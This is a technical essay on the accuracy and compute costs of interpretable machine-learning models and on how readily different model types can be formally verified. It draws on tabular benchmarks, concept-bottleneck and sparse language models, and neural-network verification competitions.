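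Older simple models fall further behind complex models than the EBM does. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compared XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, with logistic regression and decision trees on seven data sets. It used the macro F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms in each category and averages the results. Even the better of the two simple models trailed XGBoost on every data set, by a median of 3.6 points and a mean of 6.1. The gap was 1.5 points on both German credit records and a set of bank customers, 9.8 points for predicting forest type, and 19 points for recognising the phases of hand gestures. Better tree-building programs might close part of these gaps, but they usually add only a point or two of accuracy.

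A developer working on one task can measure the gap between simple and complex models before choosing one, so the average gap on other tasks hardly matters. A government rule for all tabular data would also cover the tasks where the gap is large, unless the government allows exceptions. It could identify some of these tasks in advance, such as those that use measurements from physical instruments.

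### Which simple model suits which data

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. The results show how much the choice of simple model matters, but not how far simple models trail complex ones, because the comparison included no black-box models.

On the 137 data sets with a numerical outcome, the EBM was the most accurate. Next came symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, together with another additive model and polynomials. Single trees and linear models did worse. The best choice depended on the data in fairly predictable ways:

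- Linear models did badly when the relationship was strongly curved, and trees when it was nearly a straight line.
- Symbolic regression did well on small samples and with many inputs. On larger samples it lost ground, apparently because the program kept choosing short formulas when the data could have supported longer ones.
- When one input was closely related to the outcome, all the methods performed about equally well.

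On the 79 data sets with a yes-or-no outcome, the EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes did poorly, but the other methods had no consistent ranking. Billa and colleagues tried to use features of the data, such as size and balance, to predict which of two methods would do better, and mostly failed. A developer who wants a simple classifier therefore has to try several kinds.

Billa and colleagues found that GOSDT, a program that searches for the best small tree, took about 100 times as long to train as an ordinary greedy tree program. Its trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate, although optimised trees have usually been more accurate than greedy ones in other comparisons. The settings may explain the lower accuracy, because each extra leaf had to correct the predictions for at least 1% of the training examples, which rules out many useful leaves on a large data set.

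The training times are modest in absolute terms. Billa and colleagues capped the training of each final model at five minutes, and newer programs such as PRAXIS find good trees much faster. Additive models aren't especially slow either. In the TabArena benchmark, the EBM with default settings took 4.7 seconds per thousand training examples, compared with 1.9 for XGBoost and 6.8 for CatBoost. Tuning took about 22 minutes per thousand examples for the EBM and 109 for RealMLP. A tuned EBM makes a thousand predictions in about 0.02 seconds, while a tuned TabPFNv2 takes 0.46 seconds even with a graphics processor.

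### How far to trust a tie

Two models can appear equal because the test was too small to separate them. The German credit data contain only 1,000 people, and each test in the TabArena benchmark uses a third of them. Suppose two models give different answers for 10% of people. With 333 test cases, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the test would usually miss a true gap of one point. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes about 4,000 test cases. Repeating the test with different divisions of the same 1,000 people helps only partly, because that sample may be unusual.

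Small tests can hide an advantage of either model, so they don't systematically favour simple ones. Combining many data sets reveals small differences that no single data set can show, as with RealMLP's eight wins out of nine. But "no significant difference" on one small table is poor evidence that a simple model performs as well as a complex one.

The data sets may also be unrepresentative. Erickson and colleagues rejected about 95% of the candidates because they were duplicates, were too small, had quality or licensing problems, or weren't real prediction tasks on tables. Only 13 of the 196 data sets in an earlier benchmark by McElfresh and colleagues met these criteria. Rudin and colleagues cite that benchmark as evidence that there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

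The accepted data sets are limited to between 500 and 250,000 training examples, and Erickson and colleagues left out data whose patterns change over time. With millions of examples, complex models might outperform simple ones by more, because more data make it easier to learn the small, real patterns that give them an advantage. Billa and colleagues did test models on data whose outcomes were distributed differently from those in the training data. For numerical outcomes, trees and polynomials dropped in the rankings, while additive models stayed near the top. The comparison included no black-box model, so it can't show whether complex models would have done better.

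Benchmark data has usually been cleaned. Only nine of the 216 data sets that Billa and colleagues used had any missing values. Simple models depend on good inputs, so careful preparation may help them more than it helps a large network, which can combine inputs in useful ways itself. Benchmarks may therefore overstate how well simple models do on messy data. Rudin and colleagues argue that messy data favors simple models, because people can see and correct the flaws in a readable model, as the power company's engineers did with the manhole data, while the flaws of a black box stay hidden. If so, benchmarks understate the value of simple models. The broad comparisons don't settle this, because in none of them could people inspect the models and repair the data.

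### Additive models that are too large to read

The EBM's good results are also weaker evidence for simple models because an EBM can have many parts. With 300 inputs, it can have 300 curves, plus a term for each pair of inputs. The EBMs in the table of AUC scores are also averages of several models. EBMs with default settings have a mean score only about 0.2 points lower on the nine tasks, but they too are averages of eight models trained on different parts of the data.

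Billa and colleagues distinguish models that a person can work through as a whole from models whose parts a person can examine one at a time. A short tree can be read as a whole, but a large additive model can be read only in parts. Reading the parts can still be valuable. If the blood pressure curve shows predicted risk falling as pressure rises above a dangerous level, a doctor can question that curve without studying the others. But nobody can easily see what 300 curves add up to for an unusual patient.

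Some researchers use "interpretable" even more loosely. Elhadri and colleagues present a neural network that makes predictions by adding up learned features, each described by a short rule. It nearly matches XGBoost on most of their data sets, and they call it fully interpretable, but an average prediction on the forest data involves 115 active features. The rules also describe the features only partially. On the income data, one rule covers 24% of the training examples that strongly activate its feature.

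Additive models don't have to be large. The FICO model, for example, used 11 inputs and lost little accuracy. But no broad benchmark here reports how accuracy changes as the number of curves falls to about ten, which regulators would need to know to set a size limit. The evidence that simple models nearly match complex ones is therefore strongest for additive models of any size and weaker for models that fit on a page.

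### Proposals to require interpretable models

Rudin's 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* made two proposals. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would let organisations use black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The default Rudin and colleagues proposed in 2024 would apply in areas such as predicting reoffending, where outcomes are noisy and studies of similar problems have found that simple models do well. In an April 2026 keynote, Rudin again argued that nothing justifies choosing a black box by default in such areas when interpretable models perform just as well.

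The effect of the stricter proposal depends on what "the same level" means. The EBM would displace the best model on none of the nine tasks above if the law allowed no loss, and on six if it allowed a loss of one AUC point. With a test set as small as the one for German credit, a court could not reliably tell whether a model met the standard.

The stricter proposal would also make the organisation that wants to use a black box responsible for searching for an interpretable model. That organisation has the data and can usually afford the computing time. Rudin and colleagues recommend measuring the accuracy of black boxes first, then trying to match it with modern interpretable methods. For most tables, this would take hours or days of work. They acknowledge that interpretable models are not easier to design, so the main expense is likely to be the time of people who understand both the methods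 and the subject.

However, an organisation that prefers a black box has little reason to search hard for a simple model. Rudin and colleagues point out that companies often want to keep their models secret from competitors. Such a company could train one poor decision tree and cite its accuracy to claim that no good simple model exists. A complete list of near-best trees from a program such as TreeFARMS would be stronger evidence, but it wouldn't rule out a good additive model.

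Moving the burden to the public is also difficult, because a defendant or a rejected borrower would have to find a better model without the training data. A hospital that buys software is often in the same position. Independent researchers could look for one if they had the data. In the FICO competition, outsiders found simple models that the organisers hadn't expected, but only because the company published its data. For medical records, a regulator would probably have to give approved researchers confidential access and decide who pays them.

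## Readable models for images and language, and what they give up

Rudin's argument for simple models does not cover most image and language tasks, where large networks do best. Researchers who want readable models for these tasks therefore keep a large network and make part of it readable. The drawbacks range from losing a few percentage points of accuracy to needing hundreds of times the computing power, depending largely on how much of the network a person should be able to follow.

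### Named concepts and familiar-looking parts

In a concept bottleneck network, all information about an image passes through a list of named concepts. For a photograph of a bird, the first part of the network estimates whether the wings are black, whether the bill is hooked, and so on. The second part, often a weighted sum, predicts the species from those estimates alone. Someone who knows birds can read the weights, correct a wrong estimate and see how the prediction changes. But someone has to label the training photographs with these concepts as well as the species.

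Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. Their ordinary network named the wrong species 17.5% of the time. The bottleneck network was wrong 19.9% of the time when they trained its two parts together, and 24.3% when they trained one after the other. The bottleneck network did slightly better than the ordinary one at grading arthritis from knee X-rays.

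The gap between 19.9% and 24.3% may come partly from information in the concept scores that a reader would miss. A score for "black wings" is a number between 0 and 1. If the species labels influence that number during training, the network can learn to give 0.71 to one black-winged species and 0.74 to another. Researchers call this concept leakage. It improves the predictions but makes the concepts less trustworthy.

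Without leakage, the list of concepts caps the network's accuracy. If two species of sparrow have the same entry for every concept, even perfect estimates of the concepts can't tell them apart. Suppose such pairs account for 10% of the photographs and both members of each pair are equally common. The network then gets at least 5% of all photographs wrong, however long it trains. These errors occur because the restricted class of models can't express the difference between the species, and only a longer list of concepts can reduce them.

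*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) confirms that bottleneck models are often still less accurate than opaque networks. A common fix is to add a side channel, a set of unnamed neurons that carry extra information past the concepts to the final step. This raises accuracy, but part of each prediction then depends on information a person can't read. The paper instead proposes training the final step to imitate an opaque network's predictions, using only named concepts as inputs. Imitation can help training find better weights, but it can't add information the concepts lack, such as what distinguishes two similar sparrows.

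Prototype networks instead explain a prediction by resemblance. The best-known version, which Rudin helped develop in 2019, compares patches of a new photograph with patches from training photographs and adds up weighted similarity scores. A person can see, for example, that the network chose a species because the bird's head looks like a head in a training photograph. On the same bird photographs, replacing an ordinary network with its prototype version reduced accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and with some older networks not at all. But the network measures similarity using its own internal features, so it may count two patches as similar for reasons a person looking at them wouldn't guess.

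### A mammogram model that comes close

AsymMirai is the most favourable case for readable models in medical imaging. It is a readable version of Mirai, a network developed at MIT that estimates from a mammogram a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next five years. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues published it in *Radiology* in 2024. They kept Mirai's first layers, which turn each picture into a grid of numerical features, and replaced the rest with a comparison of the two breasts, which radiologists already make. AsymMirai finds the region where left and right differ most, which a doctor can look at, and bases the risk score on the size of that difference.

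The test covered about 210,000 mammograms from 82,000 patients. AsymMirai had an AUC of 79% for predicting cancer within one year, compared with 84% for Mirai, and 66% for cancer within five years, compared with 71%. Guessing scores 50%, so AsymMirai, using a single quantity that any radiologist understands, achieved about 85% of Mirai's advantage over guessing at one year and 76% at five years.

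Five points is still more than the largest gap between the explainable boosting machine and the best model on the nine tabular tasks, which was 1.3 points. The gap remained even though future cancer is a noisy outcome. Mammograms may contain signs of risk, such as overall tissue density, that a comparison of the left and right breasts mostly discards.

In 183 patients, AsymMirai highlighted the same tissue in successive examinations, and its three-year AUC for them was 92%. The group is small, but no one could have identified it from a risk score alone, without the readable output.

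### A language model with most of its connections removed

Language models are usually transformers, networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron has thousands of connections and typically takes part in many unrelated computations. To try to separate these computations, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most of the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, are exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

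The training program enforces this directly. After each step, it keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. It gradually lowers the number of weights it keeps, usually over the first half of training. The networks learned from Python code written by earlier OpenAI models.

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues devised 20 small tasks, each with two possible continuations of a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, another program searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the part of the network with the fewest connections that still does the task when everything outside it is frozen at its average activity. A circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

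They then compared the sparse network with an ordinary dense one that had the same loss on Python code in general. The sparse network's circuits were about 16 times smaller across the range of accuracies they tried. When they froze the circuit and left the rest of the network running, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects that a token opens a string, and a second distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, then carries the type of mark to the end of the string. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the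 network close too few brackets. The network made this mistake, and the prediction also held for ordinary dense networks of similar ability, which are harder to read.

These three circuits are the best examples, which Gao and colleagues chose to study by hand because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt anyone could have traced it without examples of the task to start from.

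### The trade-off curve and its limits

If the total number of weights stays the same and the training program sets more of them to zero, circuits become smaller and easier to read, but the loss rises. A larger network has a lower loss at each circuit size. With the number of nonzero weights held fixed, a wider network had both a lower loss and smaller circuits, because the same number of connections is spread over more neurons and the training program has more choice about which to keep. Longer training also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

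Gao and colleagues could not extend the improvement past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They suggest GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, as a goal for future work.

The sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Better methods could remove part of this waste, such as neurons that stop responding to anything during training. Another part comes from hardware, because scattered nonzero weights don't form the dense blocks of numbers that chips multiply fastest. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies dense blocks and about 60 trillion when it does anything else. Gao and colleagues think networks of this kind can never use hardware as efficiently as dense ones. A year later, *Understanding AI from the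 Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, still listed the extra compute and the limit on size as unsolved problems.

In the experiment, two networks with the same loss can differ 16-fold in how compact their circuits are. This fits the Rashomon effect, since at this small scale the restricted class contains models as good as the dense ones. But finding and running those models takes more computing power, so a developer with a fixed computing budget ends up with a weaker model.

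Small circuits for 20 tasks also leave most of the network unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights instead. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the predictions changed, and had a language model propose short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". They accepted a rule only if restoring the weight just where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the result held on ten fresh samples of text.

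| Network | Nonzero weights with a reliable short rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python (from Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 0.4% |

About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse networks had a reliable rule. Sparsity therefore makes a large difference, but at least 85% of the remaining weights still had no reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

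### A language model that routes its predictions through concepts

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable AI, took a cheaper route in August 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies the concept bottleneck to text. The company used language models to tag millions of documents, merged the tags into 33,732 named concepts, and trained a program to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with them. It then placed a concept layer between the body of a transformer and the final step that gives each possible next token a score. For a token $y$, the score is

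$$\text{score}(y)=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y)+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Here $k_i$ is the activity of named concept $i$, $K_i$ is the direction the network learned for that concept, and $W_y$ is the direction for the token. If a concept for legal contracts has an activity of 0.8 and its direction matches the word "clause" with a strength of 2, it adds 1.6 to the score of "clause". The second sum does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the network forms on its own during training. The last term is a remainder that bypasses the concepts. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute to any one prediction.

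To measure how the concept layer affects loss, Guide Labs trained two kinds of small network with and without it. One kind predicts the next token, as most language models do. The other is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and can produce several at a time. For each kind, the company found the lowest loss at four amounts of computing power $C$ and fitted the curve $L=aC^{-\alpha}$. A larger exponent $\alpha$ means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. The company used a second formula to estimate the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited data and model size.

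| Network | Exponent $\alpha$ (90% interval) | Floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.060 (0.058 to 0.062) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | 0.070 (0.067 to 0.072) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 0.053 (0.049 to 0.057) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.072 (0.069 to 0.075) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Guide Labs concludes that interpretability adds "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". The fits are evidence against a growing penalty within the range tested, because loss falls faster in the networks with concepts. But they don't establish that the offset is small and fixed. Taken literally, the fitted exponents imply that networks with concepts will eventually overtake ordinary ones, and the floors imply that the concept layer makes text more predictable. Neither is plausible, because the layer adds only a restriction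 and some labels.

Guide Labs says the smallest networks are at an artificial disadvantage. The library of concepts is the same size for every network, so it takes up 89% of the weights in a network with a body of 10 million weights and 4% in one with a body of 8 billion. If that is right, the fast improvement in the curves mainly reflects this handicap shrinking as networks grow, and the penalty that remains at large sizes is still unknown. The budgets behind the fits also span less than the three orders of magnitude that Guide Labs mentions. The largest budget is 17 times the smallest for the ordinary networks and 31 times for those with concepts.

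### Turning a gap in loss into a compute multiple

A difference of 0.05 in loss means little to most people. A more useful figure is the compute multiple, the number of times as much computing power the readable model needs to reach the ordinary model's loss. Suppose that at equal compute the readable model's loss is higher by a fraction $g$, and that both curves have the same exponent. The multiple $m$ then satisfies

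$$a(1+g)(mC)^{-\alpha}=aC^{-\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=(1+g)^{1/\alpha}$$

If an ordinary model has a loss of 2.50 and a readable one trained with the same compute has a loss of 2.55, the gap is 2%. With the exponent of 0.060 for ordinary next-token networks, the readable model needs $m=1.02^{16.7}$, or about 1.4, times as much compute to match the ordinary one. The 2% is an assumption, since Guide Labs gives no figure for the gap at equal compute.

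| Gap in loss at equal compute | Compute multiple at $\alpha=0.060$ |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 |
| 2% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 4.9 |

Because the exponent is small, closing even a small gap in loss can take a lot of compute. If the same exponent applied to the OpenAI networks, a sparse model that needs 100 times the compute to match a dense one would have a loss about 32% higher when trained with the same compute. For a sparse model that needs 1,000 times the compute, the loss would be about 51% higher.

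Closing the same gap in loss takes more compute near the floor. With a floor of 1.86, a model at a loss of 2.50 can still improve by 0.64, but a model at 2.00 can improve by only 0.14, so a gap of 0.05 is a much larger share of what remains. If the part of the loss above the floor follows its own power law and the two formulas agree at 2.50, closing a gap of 0.05 takes about 1.4 times the compute at a loss of 2.50 and 3.6 times at 2.00. The multiple of compute needed to close the same gap can therefore grow as models improve.

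Small errors in the exponent matter too. If the true exponents were 0.060 for ordinary networks and 0.055 for readable ones, the multiple would nearly double each time the ordinary model's compute grew 1,000-fold. To tell a fixed multiple from a growing one, researchers need exponents accurate to a few thousandths and free of distortions like the one from the smallest networks.

Guide Labs tested its curves by predicting the loss of Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-weight diffusion model with concepts. Training it took about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget used to fit the curves. The better of two formulas predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. At an exponent of 0.072, that error corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in compute, which is more than the factor for a 2% gap in loss.

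### Steerling-8B and its peers

Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average score of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The first column below gives the company's reported average on seven standard tests. The second leaves out the two mathematics tests. The third is the average on six tests after further training to follow instructions.

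| Model | Seven tests | Without mathematics | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 | 51.7 |

The six peers average 57.8 on the seven tests, and Steerling-8B scores about 11% lower. It beats the two weakest peers only because of its mathematics scores, and Guide Labs emphasised mathematics late in training. Without the mathematics tests, it comes last. After instruction training, it is about 26% below its peers' average.

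Averages also understate some gaps because guessing earns points. On MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, Steerling-8B scored 46.4%, while the four stronger peers scored between 63.7% and 65.9%. Guessing alone would score about 25%, so Steerling-8B's margin over guessing was only a little over half of theirs.

None of this isolates the concepts' effect on performance, because the peers had more compute and different data, and most of them are not diffusion models. Some of the shortfall is also due to a training mistake unrelated to readability. During the main training run, the program hid too many tokens at a time, and the MMLU score lost about a quarter of its peak value before a later stage of training repaired the damage. Comparing Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model that lacks the concept layer, trained on the same data, would settle the matter, but Guide Labs made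 that comparison only for its smaller networks.

The company also has an interest in the result, because it offers Steerling-8B through its own product. It designed both the model and the measures of interpretability. But it released the models, so others can repeat the tests, and it published the failures of its training run in detail.

The peers are small open models released between 2023 and early 2025. Guide Labs argues from its curves that an interpretable frontier model is feasible. The size of the concept layer should be no obstacle, since it would make up less than 1% of such a model. But frontier models also go through long training by trial and error on difficult tasks, while Steerling-8B's training stopped after it had learned from examples of good answers. Nobody has measured how well the concepts survive this later training.

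### Predictions that bypass the concepts

Guide Labs measures how much of each prediction passes through the concept layer by comparing the sizes of the three terms in the score. For Steerling-8B, named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% and the remainder for 12.4%. Guide Labs doesn't give the share for named concepts alone, which could be much lower. For example, if named concepts contributed 1.0 to a word's score, unnamed ones 2.5 and the remainder 0.5, the concept share would be 87.5%, but named concepts would account for only 25%.

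The company tested a smaller network without the remainder, which makes the concept share 100% by construction. Performance fell so much that the company kept the remainder. Side channels in image models serve the same purpose as the remainder. The readable part of both kinds of model leaves out something the task needs, and developers recover the accuracy by letting some information bypass it.

The concepts' names are imperfect as well. Guide Labs showed people the words most typical of each of 100 concepts, without the concept's name. The participants found a recognisable idea in 55% of their answers and called the words incoherent in 17%. A language model compared each concept's name with the words the concept promotes in Steerling-8B, and rated the match 3.8 out of 5 on average.

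Even so, the concepts have practical uses. Developers can strengthen or weaken a concept to change what the model writes without retraining it. This method scored 1.15 on the model before instruction training, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines how strongly the concept appears with how well the text reads. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.16 on an earlier version. A fixed library also gives every training run the same set of concepts.

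### Readable at one layer, or all the way through

Steerling-8B is readable at one layer. The concept layer shows exactly how much a concept for legal contracts added to the score of "clause". It doesn't show why that concept was active, because that depends on the other 96% of the weights, which form a transformer as opaque as any other. AsymMirai, which adds a simple comparison on top of Mirai's original first layers, has the same structure, as do the bottleneck and prototype networks for birds. A scorecard for loans has no hidden part, since its inputs are facts that a clerk can check.

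The weight-sparse transformers go further, because the constraint applies to every layer. They are also the smallest models and need by far the most additional compute. Barez and colleagues treat interpretability as a spectrum, and the measured losses in accuracy and efficiency roughly increase along it. Making the final step readable lowers accuracy on images by a few points and multiplies the compute needed for text by an uncertain but probably modest factor. Making connections sparse throughout the model requires 100 to 1,000 times the compute.

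Some intermediate constraints reduce performance only slightly. Barez and colleagues describe work in which an already trained language model was trained further so that each attention head drew on only a few earlier tokens, and its performance stayed close to the original. Other constraints fail because the network learns to circumvent them. In one early design, neurons within a layer competed so that only a few would respond strongly to any input. Many neurons did come to represent a single idea, but other information survived in the weak responses, and a later step in the network amplified it again.

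None of this contradicts Rudin, but it weakens the third premise of the argument that verifiability requires little sacrifice, which covers all the tasks where people want guarantees. The readable models that perform well on images and text have millions or billions of weights, so they are not simple. Even if a person can read one of a model's layers, a computer may not be able to prove anything about that layer.

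A regulation requiring "interpretable" models could therefore impose very different burdens, depending on how it defined the word. Requiring only a readable last layer would burden developers relatively little, but would leave most of the computation as hidden as before. If the regulation required readable connections throughout, developers using the methods of late 2026 would be limited to language models with tens of millions of active weights.

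## Which kinds of model can be verified

The argument that requiring verifiability sacrifices little performance assumes that simple models can be verified. A single small decision tree or scorecard usually can be, if someone can write the specification as a condition on its inputs and outputs. But combining simple models can make proofs much harder, and some very large models are easy to check because their designers gave them a form that suits verification.

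### Simple, interpretable and verifiable

Whether a system can be verified depends on the model, the specification and the proof method. Changing any one of them can turn a check that takes a second into one that never finishes. A model can be simple, interpretable or verifiable without having either of the other two properties.

The 526 random networks from the theorem about random draws form a simple class only because there are so few of them. Nobody can read a network with a billion weights, and no current program can prove much about one.

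A person can interpret an explainable boosting machine with hundreds of terms for pairs of inputs one term at a time, but the model isn't small, and finding the highest score it can give is NP-hard in general. For example, suppose each input is one person's yes-or-no answer, and the score rises by one point for each pair of rivals whose answers differ. Finding the highest score then means splitting the people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are separated, which is the NP-hard problem called max-cut. Without pair terms, finding the highest score is easy, because a program can find the highest value of each input's curve within the permitted range and add those values up.

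Two-level lattice networks can be verified even when they are large and hard to read. They combine many linear formulas in a fixed pattern of minimums and maximums that specialised programs can check quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists examples with up to 67 million parameters, although many of these are zero.

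Readability can mean that each action is quick to compute or that the whole program is short. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, rewrote small policies as plain step-by-step code. Trees took less time to compute one action, but the code for a compact neural network could be shorter than the code for a large tree.

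### A braking tree checked by hand

Suppose a decision tree controls a slow vehicle. Its inputs are the distance to the nearest obstacle and the vehicle's speed, and the specification is "never accelerate when the obstacle is under five metres away". The tree has four leaves, each covering a rectangular region of inputs.

| Leaf | Distance | Speed | Action | Overlap with "under 5 m" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
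| 1 | under 10 m | above 3 m/s | brake | under 5 m, above 3 m/s |
| 2 | under 10 m | 3 m/s or less | accelerate | under 5 m, 3 m/s or less |
| 3 | 10 m or more | above 14 m/s | hold speed | none |
| 4 | 10 m or more | 14 m/s or less | accelerate | none |

Only leaves that accelerate can violate the specification. Leaf 4 is safe because no distance is both at least 10 metres and under 5 metres. Leaf 2 overlaps the forbidden region, and any point in the overlap is a counterexample, such as a distance of 4 metres and a speed of 2 m/s. If the developer changes leaf 2 to "hold speed", only leaf 4 still accelerates, so the specification holds for every possible distance and speed.

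For a tree with $n$ leaves and $d$ inputs, this method needs at most about $n\times d$ comparisons, so a computer can check a tree with a million leaves, which no person could read. The same idea can be used to check robustness. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that computes, for each leaf with a wrong answer, the smallest change that would move a given input into that leaf's region. If every such change is larger than the limit in the specification, no change within that limit can make the tree's answer wrong.

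### Why the same check is hard for a neural network

Most of the networks that researchers verify consist of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any given pattern of which neurons output zero, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods check quickly. But 300 neurons have $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$, such patterns, which is too many to check one by one.

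No shortcut is likely to work in every case, because ReLU networks can represent logic puzzles. Let the inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 for true and 0 for false, and take the condition "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A neuron that computes

$$\max(0,\ b-a-c)$$

outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. With one such neuron for each condition, the sum of their outputs is the number of failed conditions. The specification "the output is always at least 1" is then true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Extra neurons can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Deciding whether puzzles of this kind have a solution is NP-complete, so a program that verified every ReLU network quickly would also solve all of these puzzles quickly. One hidden layer is enough for the construction.

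Verification programs get round this by first calculating rough limits on each neuron's output and splitting the problem only where those limits are too loose. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and the output

$$y=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$$

The specification is $y\le1.5$. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the rough limit on $y$ is 2, which is too high to prove the specification. The limit is loose because the two neurons can't both be on. The program therefore splits the problem into two cases. If $x$ is positive, the second neuron is off, and if $x$ is negative, the first is off. Either way, $y$ is at most 1, which completes the proof. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with each neuron the program has to split, but many neurons stay on or off throughout a small region and need no split.

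### What current programs can check

In July 2026, 13 programs for verifying neural networks competed on a common set of checks, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main part had 3,373 checks, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its developers wrote with an AI coding agent over two months, settled 3,108.

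Proofs are much harder to produce than counterexamples. A deliberately basic entry tried a standard attack and then computed limits without splitting into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs.

The score of 94% doesn't predict how often a proof would succeed on a new network, because competitors voted on which sets of checks to include, and the people who proposed some of the sets had removed the easiest ones. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but some checks on the largest one let only a single pixel vary. The same network was also the largest in the 2025 competition. One set of checks covered vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. These networks had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Steerling-8B, the readable language model from Guide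 Labs, has about 100,000 times as many.

The best-known application is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs. The specifications cover whole ranges of positions and speeds. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check.

Robustness proofs for image classifiers can take too long even when developers have trained the networks to make proofs easier. The competition report describes 60,000 such checks with α,β-CROWN, each with a limit of 1,000 seconds. About 5% ran out of time, and the share reached 14% for one wide network. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that verifiers can't, in a reasonable time, certify networks trained only against known attacks, and that training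 for proofs lowers ordinary accuracy.

The verification programs have bugs too. In the main part of the competition, the winner gave one wrong or unsupported answer and the fourth-placed program gave 94. Others can easily confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can't easily confirm a claim that none exists if it comes without a proof. Ladner and colleagues therefore want future competitions to require proofs that others can check.

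### Different questions about the same model

Decision trees and linear models have clear advantages over neural networks, but neither is easy to analyse for every purpose. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares all three on models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. In the table below, "fast" means that the time an analysis takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems for which no known method is fast in every case.

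| Question about a loan decision | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the fewest facts that would have to change to reverse it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts settle it, whatever the others are? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | NP-complete | fast | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many applicants with these facts would the model accept? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

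The second question has the same form as the braking check, which fixed the distance and let the speed vary. For specifications like these, the results support Rudin and colleagues' statement that simple models are easier to verify. Trees and linear models switch order on the last two questions.

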